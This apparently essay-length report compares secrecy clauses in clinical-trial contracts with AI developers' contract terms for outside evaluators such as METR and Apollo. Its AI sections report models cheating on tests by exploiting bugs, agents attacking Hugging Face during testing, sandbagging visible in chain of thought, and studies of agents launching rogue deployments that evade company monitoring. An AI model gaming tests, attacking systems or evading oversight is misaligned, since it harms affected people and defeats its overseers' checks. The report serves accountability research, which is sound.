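If registration prevents researchers from picking favourable outcomes after seeing the results, fewer trials should report success. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

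Registration is only one possible cause of the drop. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so no trial published earlier could have used it, and the effect of registration is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and earlier researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. The public institute's trials are also weak evidence of how companies behave.

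A comparison of studies from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies whose authors had publicly recorded their plans in advance with similar studies whose authors had not. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. This is a good reason not to credit registration with the whole drop in heart trials. It does not refute Kaplan and Irvin, because psychologists had chosen for themselves whether to preregister, and psychology differs from medicine in many ways.

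### Outcome switching in leading journals

A register entry can expose outcome switching only if someone compares it with the paper. Mathieu's team compared the two for the 147 adequately registered trials and found that the primary outcome differed in 46. They could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford went further and tried to get the papers corrected. Its COMPare project checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over several months from October 2015. All five endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and explain any changes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. The articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without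 saying so, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*.

Those totals show that peer reviewers and editors at some of the best-known journals were not reliably checking papers against the plans. They count a minor secondary measure the same as a trial's main result, so they do not mean that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion.

COMPare sent a correction letter to the journal for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none, although the editors of both had signed the 2004 statement on registration. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published letters but objected that COMPare relied on register entries and early protocols that could be out of date. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome before they see any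 data, but the objection would be stronger if the articles had declared the changes, as CONSORT requires.

Many of the researchers who replied did not seem to know the rules. In a companion paper on their responses, Goldacre and colleagues describe some who thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had begun, and others who argued that readers should trust them. Some of the misreporting therefore probably came from ignorance rather than an attempt to deceive, though the effect on readers is the same.

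Such disputes continue. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy, in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, described a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry* about a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity. According to Kennedy, the FDA judged the trial negative, but the journal published it as positive. He spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial records and legal filings to make the case, which few journal readers could do.

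Such comparisons are also impossible without a paper. A company that registers a trial on time but never submits a paper has complied with ICMJE's rule, and doctors will know that the trial took place but not what it found. Closing that gap required laws that make sponsors post the results themselves.

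## Laws that require trial results to be reported

Three years after New York sued GSK over paroxetine, the US Congress made reporting trial results a legal duty, amid concern that sponsors were suppressing results, switching outcomes and leaving out harms. Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires a summary of each covered trial's results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a register many sponsors already used because journals required it. The summary is due whether or not anyone publishes a paper (Zarin, 2011). The health department did not issue the detailed regulation, known as the final rule, until September 2016, and it took effect in January 2017.

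### Who must report, and when

The regulation's current text, in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), covers controlled trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. A trial with a single group of patients counts as controlled if it has a planned outcome. Any covered trial must also have some connection to the United States. The regulation exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early studies that mainly test safety, and small studies of whether a device is workable.

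Each trial has one "responsible party" that must report the results, which is the sponsor by default. The sponsor can pass this duty to the lead investigator only if that person runs the trial, controls the data and has the right to publish the results. A company therefore cannot keep a veto over publication and also make the investigator responsible for unreported results.

The results are due one year after the last patient's final examination for the primary outcome, even if the trial was stopped early. A sponsor can delay this by certifying, before the deadline, that it is still developing a product the FDA has not yet approved. The results are then due 30 days after approval, or once the sponsor has withdrawn its application and not resubmitted it for 210 days, and in any case within two years of the certificate. So the results of a failed drug should appear within about three years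 of the trial's completion. The UK's model contract of May 2025 set no such limit for failed drugs. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, describes a similar delay for new uses of approved products.

Sponsors can also ask for more time if they have a good reason. Waiting for a journal to accept a paper generally does not qualify, according to guidance from UCLA. ICMJE does not treat results on the register as prior publication, so researchers can post their results without losing the chance to publish them in a journal.

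Failing to report trial results, or submitting false or misleading information, breaks federal law. The FDA can seek fines of over $10,000 a day for continued failure, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* (2026). At that rate, one overdue trial could cost its sponsor more than $3.6 million a year. If the health department helped pay for the trial, the department must also withhold the remaining grant money.

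### Tables without an interpretation

A sponsor must fill in tables showing how many patients started and finished the trial, their characteristics at the start, and each group's results for every primary and secondary outcome. It must list all deaths, all serious adverse events, and any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a group. It must also upload the protocol and the statistical plan, though it may black out trade secrets. Readers can compare these documents with the reported results to check whether the sponsor switched outcomes.

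The duty to report results applies regardless of the publication clause, because it falls on the party that holds the data. The protocol for the spinal-disc graft trial, *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, makes the data the sponsor's "exclusive property". If section 801 covers a trial with such terms, the sponsor must still post the results. But the law does not cancel the clause, so the investigator still needs the sponsor's consent to publish a paper, speak at a conference or explain why the results matter.

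That explanation can be the most important part. A doctor could not have learned from a table of iron levels that Olivieri thought deferiprone was failing many patients. The table would also have come too late for patients who needed a warning during the trial.

The sponsor also chooses many of the labels for adverse events. In Study 329, GSK recorded suicidal acts under "emotional lability", which was common enough on paroxetine to pass the 5% threshold for the public table. But the regulation requires only a "descriptive term", so the table might have used the same label, and readers would not have known what it covered.

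Congress told the National Institutes of Health to decide whether sponsors could write summaries to go with the tables "without being misleading or promotional". The final rule did not require summaries, after public comments questioned whether sponsors could write accurate ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDAAA Asked & NIH Answered*. Omitting this requirement was a reasonable precaution against advertising, but it leaves readers to interpret the tables themselves.

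### The entry on restrictive agreements

A less familiar part of the law, headed "Certain Agreements", covers publication clauses. The responsible party must state whether the lead investigator works for the sponsor and, if not, whether any agreement "restricts in any manner" the investigator's freedom to discuss or publish the results after the trial. Agreements that only protect patients' privacy do not count.

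*Characterizing Sponsor-Imposed Restrictions on Disclosing Results of Clinical Trials* (Williams, Tse and Zarin, 2009) examined the 594 studies with posted results in August 2009, less than a year after the requirement took effect. In 513 of them, the sponsor did not employ the lead investigator, and 415 of those 513 entries (81%) reported a restriction on disclosing results.

| What the sponsor could do | Studies | Share of 513 |
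|---|---|---|
| Nothing: no restriction reported | 98 | 19% |
| Review the text during a delay of up to 60 days | 35 | 7% |
| Review the text during a delay of 61 to 180 days | 72 | 14% |
| Review and comment on other terms | 60 | 12% |
| Remove confidential information or delay disclosure | 103 | 20% |
| Forbid disclosure or withhold a required consent | 78 | 15% |
| Control the content in an unspecified way | 57 | 11% |
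| Other, or no description | 10 | 2% |

Among industry-sponsored studies, 405 of 436 (93%) had a restriction on publication, almost the same share as in the Danish protocols from 1994 to 2013. Williams and colleagues could use the register entries to distinguish a short review from a veto, which was not possible in the protocol studies. About one study in seven banned the investigator from publishing or required the sponsor's consent. Some of the bans may have been temporary, because in 153 studies the investigator only had to wait until the results from all the sites were out. But in 65 of those, the entry gave no date after which the investigator could publish anyway.

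The count relies on sponsors' descriptions of their own contracts, often in standard phrases, so the figures partly reflect the templates of a few dozen companies. The entry also appears only with the results, long after the patients have enrolled, which is too late for many of the people who could use it. It does not include the clause itself, and sponsors that never post results do not have to fill it in.

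The register could still help journal editors catch statements of independence like those Kasenda and colleagues found to conflict with trial protocols. If the sponsor has already posted the results, an editor can check an author's statement against the register in a few minutes, without asking for a confidential contract.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, requires sponsors of medicine trials to post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end. They must also post a summary for laypeople, as the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) explains. Both go into the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), the EU's public register. The agency runs the register, but each member state supervises the trials on its territory and enforces the rules.

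The lay summary describes the results to patients in words, which the American tables do not. But the sponsor writes it, so it may be promotional, a risk the American rule avoided. Neither system gives the investigator a place to record disagreement.

The EU has also allowed more commercial secrecy. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, says that under the original system sponsors could defer publishing various trial documents, depending on how sensitive the documents were and how far the drug had advanced. Some deferrals could last until seven years after the trial. In June 2024 the agency removed most deferrals, but sponsors can still black out confidential passages. Pink Sheet's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reports full-page redactions and concern that national authorities were not challenging sponsors.

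Since 28 April 2026, United Kingdom law has required sponsors to register their trials, publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end, and offer participants the findings in a form they can understand. The first deadlines under the new rules fall in 2027, so it is too early to measure compliance.

### How many results are missing

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), a study from Oxford, was the first full check of the American rule. It described compliance as "poor, and not improving". Of the 4,209 trials due to report, 40.9% had posted results within the one-year deadline and 63.8% had posted them at any time, according to HealthDay (2020).

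Universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely than companies to break the reporting rules, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). Companies also did better in France. The drug bulletin Prescrire reports in *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) that 69% of private-sector trials completed there in 2021 had results on a register within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials.

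More American trial results are public now, though estimates of the missing share differ. An FDA press release (2026) described an internal analysis in which 29.6% of trials that very probably fell under the law and were past their reporting deadline had no results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026), a page from a campaign group for trial transparency, cites an estimate of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool. Both figures are lower than the 36% in the Oxford study, but the three counts may not include the same kinds of trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results still took more than a year to appear on average, though some of those delays may have been legal.

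The FDA's figure counts all missing results, favourable or not, and includes some publicly funded trials. It therefore cannot show that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often", as the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the press release. A company could also report nearly all its trials and still withhold the results of the one that matters most to doctors.

European estimates differ even more. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner) describes a study of the first 234 trials due to report on the new register. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had not made substantive results public for the other 98 (42%). By November 2026, however, fewer than 10% of due trials lacked results, according to the agency's own figures, cited in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical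 trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026).

Some of that change may be real, because health groups had complained in June and the agency had stepped up its reminders to sponsors. But the two counts also seem to measure different things. The study counted a trial as non-compliant if its summary lacked data for the main outcome or the sponsor had blacked them out, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Regulators do not appear to check whether an uploaded document contains the required information. Bruckner also points out that an exact count requires knowing which sponsors have received extensions.

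### Why the fines had little effect

Before the FDA can fine anyone, it sends a private warning called a pre-notice, reviews the trial again, and may then issue a formal notice of noncompliance. The recipient then has 30 days to correct the problem, according to FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*. A sponsor can therefore miss the reporting deadline and wait for a letter before posting the results, with little risk of a fine.

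The FDA never sent most sponsors a letter. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The agency's list of the eight formal notices shows no fines. In October 2026, it sent two more formal notices, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

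One reason for the inaction is that FDA staff have to search a trial's files to decide whether the law covers it, which TranspariMED blames on bad drafting. This explains why the agency cannot fine thousands of sponsors at once, but it is a weaker excuse when staff have already done that work and issued a formal notice. However, the list records response letters in six of the first eight cases, so those sponsors may have corrected the problem before the FDA considered a fine.

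Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to impose penalties. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. European countries can also fine sponsors, but Prescrire says they rarely do.

Fines are also poorly suited to many of the people who break the rules. A company may hide a result to protect sales, but an academic often has nothing to gain from writing up a treatment that failed. Universities might report more results if they gave staff time to do it and had a manager check the deadlines than if they were threatened with fines that nobody expects the FDA to impose.

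Under the regulation, the government did not require sponsors to post results for trials that ended before January 2017 if the FDA approved the product only after the trial ended. The journalist Charles Seife and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, challenged this in Seife v. HHS. In February 2020, a federal judge in New York ruled that the 2007 Act did require those results. The ruling restored the duty for almost ten years of trials, but enforcement remained weak.

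### Tracking sponsors by name

The FDA was not publishing compliance figures, so researchers at Oxford built a website that did. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late. It also ranks the sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The ranking can embarrass individual sponsors in a way that a national average cannot, and the list shows a low-ranked university which trial results it still has to report.

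The clearest signs that such pressure works come from Europe. In 2018 Ben Goldacre's group reported in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* that half of the trials on the EU's older register were non-compliant, and proposed tracking individual trials and sponsors. DeVito, Morley and colleagues (2024) found in *Availability of results of clinical trials registered on EU Clinical Trials Register* that compliance has since risen. But regulators in six European countries also began asking sponsors for missing results, and TranspariMED called their efforts "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. In the United States, where the Oxford site had named sponsors but the FDA rarely contacted them, the 2020 study found no improvement. Public lists may work best when a regulator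 also contacts the sponsors they name.

The FDA tried this on a large scale for the first time on 30 March 2026. It emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers, associated with over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The emails were automated because reviewing each case would have taken too many staff. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expected hundreds of missing results to be reported in response. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind the petition for fines, feared the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients under freedom-of-information law, check which of them have posted their results, and name those that have not.

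## OpenAI's contract terms for outside evaluators

American law can require a sponsor to post a trial's results even when the sponsor's contract stops an investigator from publishing a paper. Outside evaluation of AI has no widely established mandatory standards, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, so what an evaluator may publish depends mainly on its contract with the developer.

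The earliest of these contracts gave evaluators no right to publish. In early 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, ran pilot evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later said that these pilots should not be called audits. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and "didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would influence the release, and OpenAI did not let it test the final version of GPT-4.

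Dong and Olivieri worked at universities that expected them to publish, and contract clauses took away their freedom to do so. An AI evaluator that signs a nondisclosure agreement is bound to secrecy by default, so its contract has to grant it a right to publish.

### The clauses OpenAI published

In its November 2025 blog post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI reproduces three excerpts, which it calls illustrative, from its contracts for testing models before release. Two concern a "Supplier" that performs services for OpenAI. The third concerns a "Researcher" and uses different defined terms, so the excerpts probably come from at least two kinds of contract. A given evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms, and the full contracts may contain deadlines or exceptions that OpenAI did not publish.

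The supplier contract lets evaluators use their work for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication, provided that they get written permission before disclosing OpenAI's confidential information and submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing anything.

The approval condition gives OpenAI a veto even over a report with no confidential information, since the evaluator has to meet all three conditions. The printed wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its grounds for refusing, much like the consent clause in Dong's contract for the Synthroid study. OpenAI could therefore also delay a report until after a model's launch, when many customers have already decided whether to use it.

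The contract also does not specify who owns the evaluator's work. Either the evaluator "retains" the right to use it or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI would need to license the right back only if it owned the work, so OpenAI presumably owns the work under some agreements.

The definition of confidential information gives OpenAI a second way to object to a report. It covers anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's products, technology and research, as well as the evaluator's own work product, which would include test results as soon as the evaluator produces them. Some trial contracts expressly exempt the study's results, as the Law Insider sample clause did.

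The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator needs permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve a report. Readers who don't know this may think the report is more independent than it is, as with some of the medical papers that Kasenda and colleagues checked against their protocols. Information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator is no longer confidential, so OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts, but the terms it did not publish are still secret.

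The researcher contract ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information. A finding about GPT-4o delayed by two years would have come too late for most decisions about using the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-4o from August 2024, followed by seven evaluations of newer OpenAI models by the end of June 2026.

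Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. In general, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. OpenAI's training methods could qualify for many years. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that a model's tendency to deceive users is a trade secret, but an evaluator that disputed such a claim might have to go to court.

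The researcher contract also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the researcher tries to limit them. The excerpts contain no exception for a voluntary warning. An evaluator might find a serious danger in an unreleased model that OpenAI's staff were already using. If no law required a report, the evaluator would face the same problem as Olivieri, who had no legal duty to warn doctors outside Canada.

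### What a model's release changes

Evaluators often test a model before the public can use it. Under the supplier contract, the output of a "non-public" model is confidential, and so is any work the evaluator produces by using one. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests a model early and waits for its release before publishing, this restriction no longer applies, but the evaluator still needs approval. The researcher contract has looser terms for released models.

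| Version tested | Supplier contract | Researcher contract |
|---|---|---|
| Already released | OpenAI must approve publication | Results are not confidential in noncommercial research |
| Tested early, then released unchanged | OpenAI must approve publication | Probably the same as for a released version |
| Never released | OpenAI must approve publication and permit disclosure of confidential results | Results are confidential for two years unless OpenAI approves, and longer if they are trade secrets |

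The last row matters most for safety, because some of the most important tests use versions that the public never gets. OpenAI gives some evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, so that they can find out what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. The supplier contract treats "versions and snapshots" separately, so results from the helpful-only version stay confidential even after OpenAI releases the ordinary one. Results also stay confidential if OpenAI uses a model only internally or abandons it because it is too dangerous to release. The UK's template contract for clinical trials had a similar gap for drugs that never reached the market.

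### Reasons, payment and approved reports

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. The first reason is a good one, because OpenAI would probably share less confidential material if evaluators could publish all of it. It has given evaluators early versions of models, models with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

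Accuracy is a weaker reason for a veto, because a right to comment would be enough to correct mistakes. A veto also lets OpenAI settle a factual dispute in its own favour. The makers of Synthroid and deferiprone both argued that the findings they opposed were wrong.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results, which removes the most obvious reason to please it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free credits. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's cooperation for its next evaluation, just as an oncologist may need access to a drug company's next trial.

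OpenAI's power to refuse publication does not show that it has used that power. OpenAI names three reports that were published after its review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on o1. It has also published some criticism of its own work. When outside assessors reviewed its safety tests for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

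METR (2026) is better evidence because it includes a finding unfavorable to OpenAI. This June 2026 summary of METR's tests of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The summary still reports that METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task prohibited. So OpenAI still required approval seven months after it published the excerpts, but it approved the unfavorable finding.

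However, approved reports cannot show how often OpenAI refuses approval. They exclude any report it blocked, and they don't show what an evaluator toned down before submitting. If OpenAI did block a report, the evaluator might be unable to say so without breaking the contract.

### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms in practice. The report, published on 26 August, covers an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

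The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data after they wrote in early drafts that the data had gaps. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the raw chains of thought, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the records. They could not run the main model involved in the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. OpenAI chose the dates they would investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

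OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. Since most of what the researchers learned at OpenAI was non-public, OpenAI could have removed most of their evidence. The removals they describe were much narrower. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI took out some figures, part of one agent's name and some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The private version of the report had more than a hundred, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

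The researchers state at the top of the report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap, the researchers could have used this statement to warn readers. Readers would still have lacked the evidence, but they would have known to be more cautious. Readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important, because they cannot see the full version.

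The statement does not cover the changes the researchers made in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. They made corrections and changed its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Some of these edits may only have made a long technical report easier to follow. But emphasis affects what readers conclude, and readers cannot compare the published version with the earlier drafts.

METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their main claims and conclusions. A better publication clause would not have removed this pressure, because it came from METR's need for future access.

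### The promise of editorial independence

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) points out that the company's announcement ten days later was less specific, naming no partner and setting no access terms.

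OpenAI also published a set of principles that day. Under these principles, outside assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions", while developers should have time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Radar Digital reports that the principles also committed OpenAI to giving evaluators editorial autonomy, within limits that protect confidential information and intellectual property.

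OpenAI would have to give up the veto in the 2025 excerpts to keep this commitment, because an evaluator that needs written approval for every publication does not have editorial autonomy. In October, while still negotiating terms with evaluators, OpenAI denied that it wanted approval over the full text of their reports.

The contracts that followed were better. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments from inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives a copy before publication and may request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may tell readers if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can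 take a disagreement over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation has a role in resolving the dispute.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

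Many AI safety researchers still thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Much of the criticism was about access, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. One remaining restriction on publication is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. If those findings showed that an internal model was dangerous, the public would have to rely on OpenAI or the committee to disclose the danger.

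## Anthropic, METR and the 2026 dispute over publication rights

Six months before OpenAI barred Transluce from publishing results about OpenAI's internal models, METR published findings about internal models at four companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. None of the four had a right to approve the report. By November 2026, Anthropic had given METR much deeper access and dropped a veto over METR's reviews, but it had also removed most of METR's best evidence from a published assessment.

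### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's raw chain of thought, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

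METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that companies "had no editorial control". METR sent them a draft one week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

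But METR also let any company leave the project silently, for any reason, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore drop out. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth took part and left.

If companies with poor controls dropped out, the industry could look safer than it is, much as unpublished trials distort the evidence on drugs. METR accepted this risk partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Some of them might have refused to join without the option to withdraw, and METR would then have had less to report.

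The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR also had what it called "a relatively high bar" for objecting to a redaction.

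METR held back some criticism too. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with the main question, as any careful author might. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This was a greater loss to readers, because METR had evidence from all four, and a customer or legislator would reasonably want to know which had the weakest controls.

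### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR was also reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic could withhold information from these reports and from METR's reviews, so METR had to judge what the company had left out.

In March METR (2026) examined five redactions, each marked with a footnote, in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them, which METR accepted, although one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. For the fifth, Anthropic cited public safety, and METR thought it should have mentioned operational security as well. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree and done little to help the public understand the risk. Readers could not check this, but they had the opinion of an outsider who had read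 the passages.

That month METR also reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of those systems, in a project that an Anthropic employee had proposed. So Anthropic was sometimes willing to invite criticism and let METR publish it.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative (METR, 2026). METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its own report (METR, 2026). Readers could see how METR's assessment had changed, which they could not do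 with the Hugging Face report.

### What Anthropic promised and what it sought

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

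The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for how both companies should embed evaluators.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic was going to pay for the work, although it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

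On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one of the sources thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. People who know about such negotiations often have a stake in them, so the sources' account may be one-sided, but Anthropic confirmed part of it.

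The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures address leaks more directly than control over a report does. But employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who knows only one company cannot easily tell whether its practices are unusual.

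An outside evaluator that keeps a developer's secrets can be a security risk, because it gives attackers a second place to look for them. At the end of August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed that they had not reached any sensitive information.

Anthropic replied that the Reuters account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. According to Stan, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

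The first part of Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with a review that METR published a week later. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, yet Anthropic still had the right to veto that review. Anthropic may have been describing its usual practice, or the new terms it was about to announce. Either way, an evaluator could not have relied on the reply unless its contract was changed.

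The approval right over new firms also poorly fits Anthropic's stated reason, since a right to comment would be enough to correct a new firm's mistakes. A new firm also has less reputation to draw on if it wants to complain publicly about a blocked report. If the approval right covers Accenture, Anthropic both pays that evaluator and decides whether it may publish.

Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that let evaluators publish companies' confidential details without the companies' consent. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such generous terms, and both were negotiating to protect confidential information. The description may misstate a clause that allowed evaluators to publish their conclusions, or one that barred them from publishing secrets, so it is not good evidence that any evaluator had the right to publish confidential details without consent.

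### The October terms for METR

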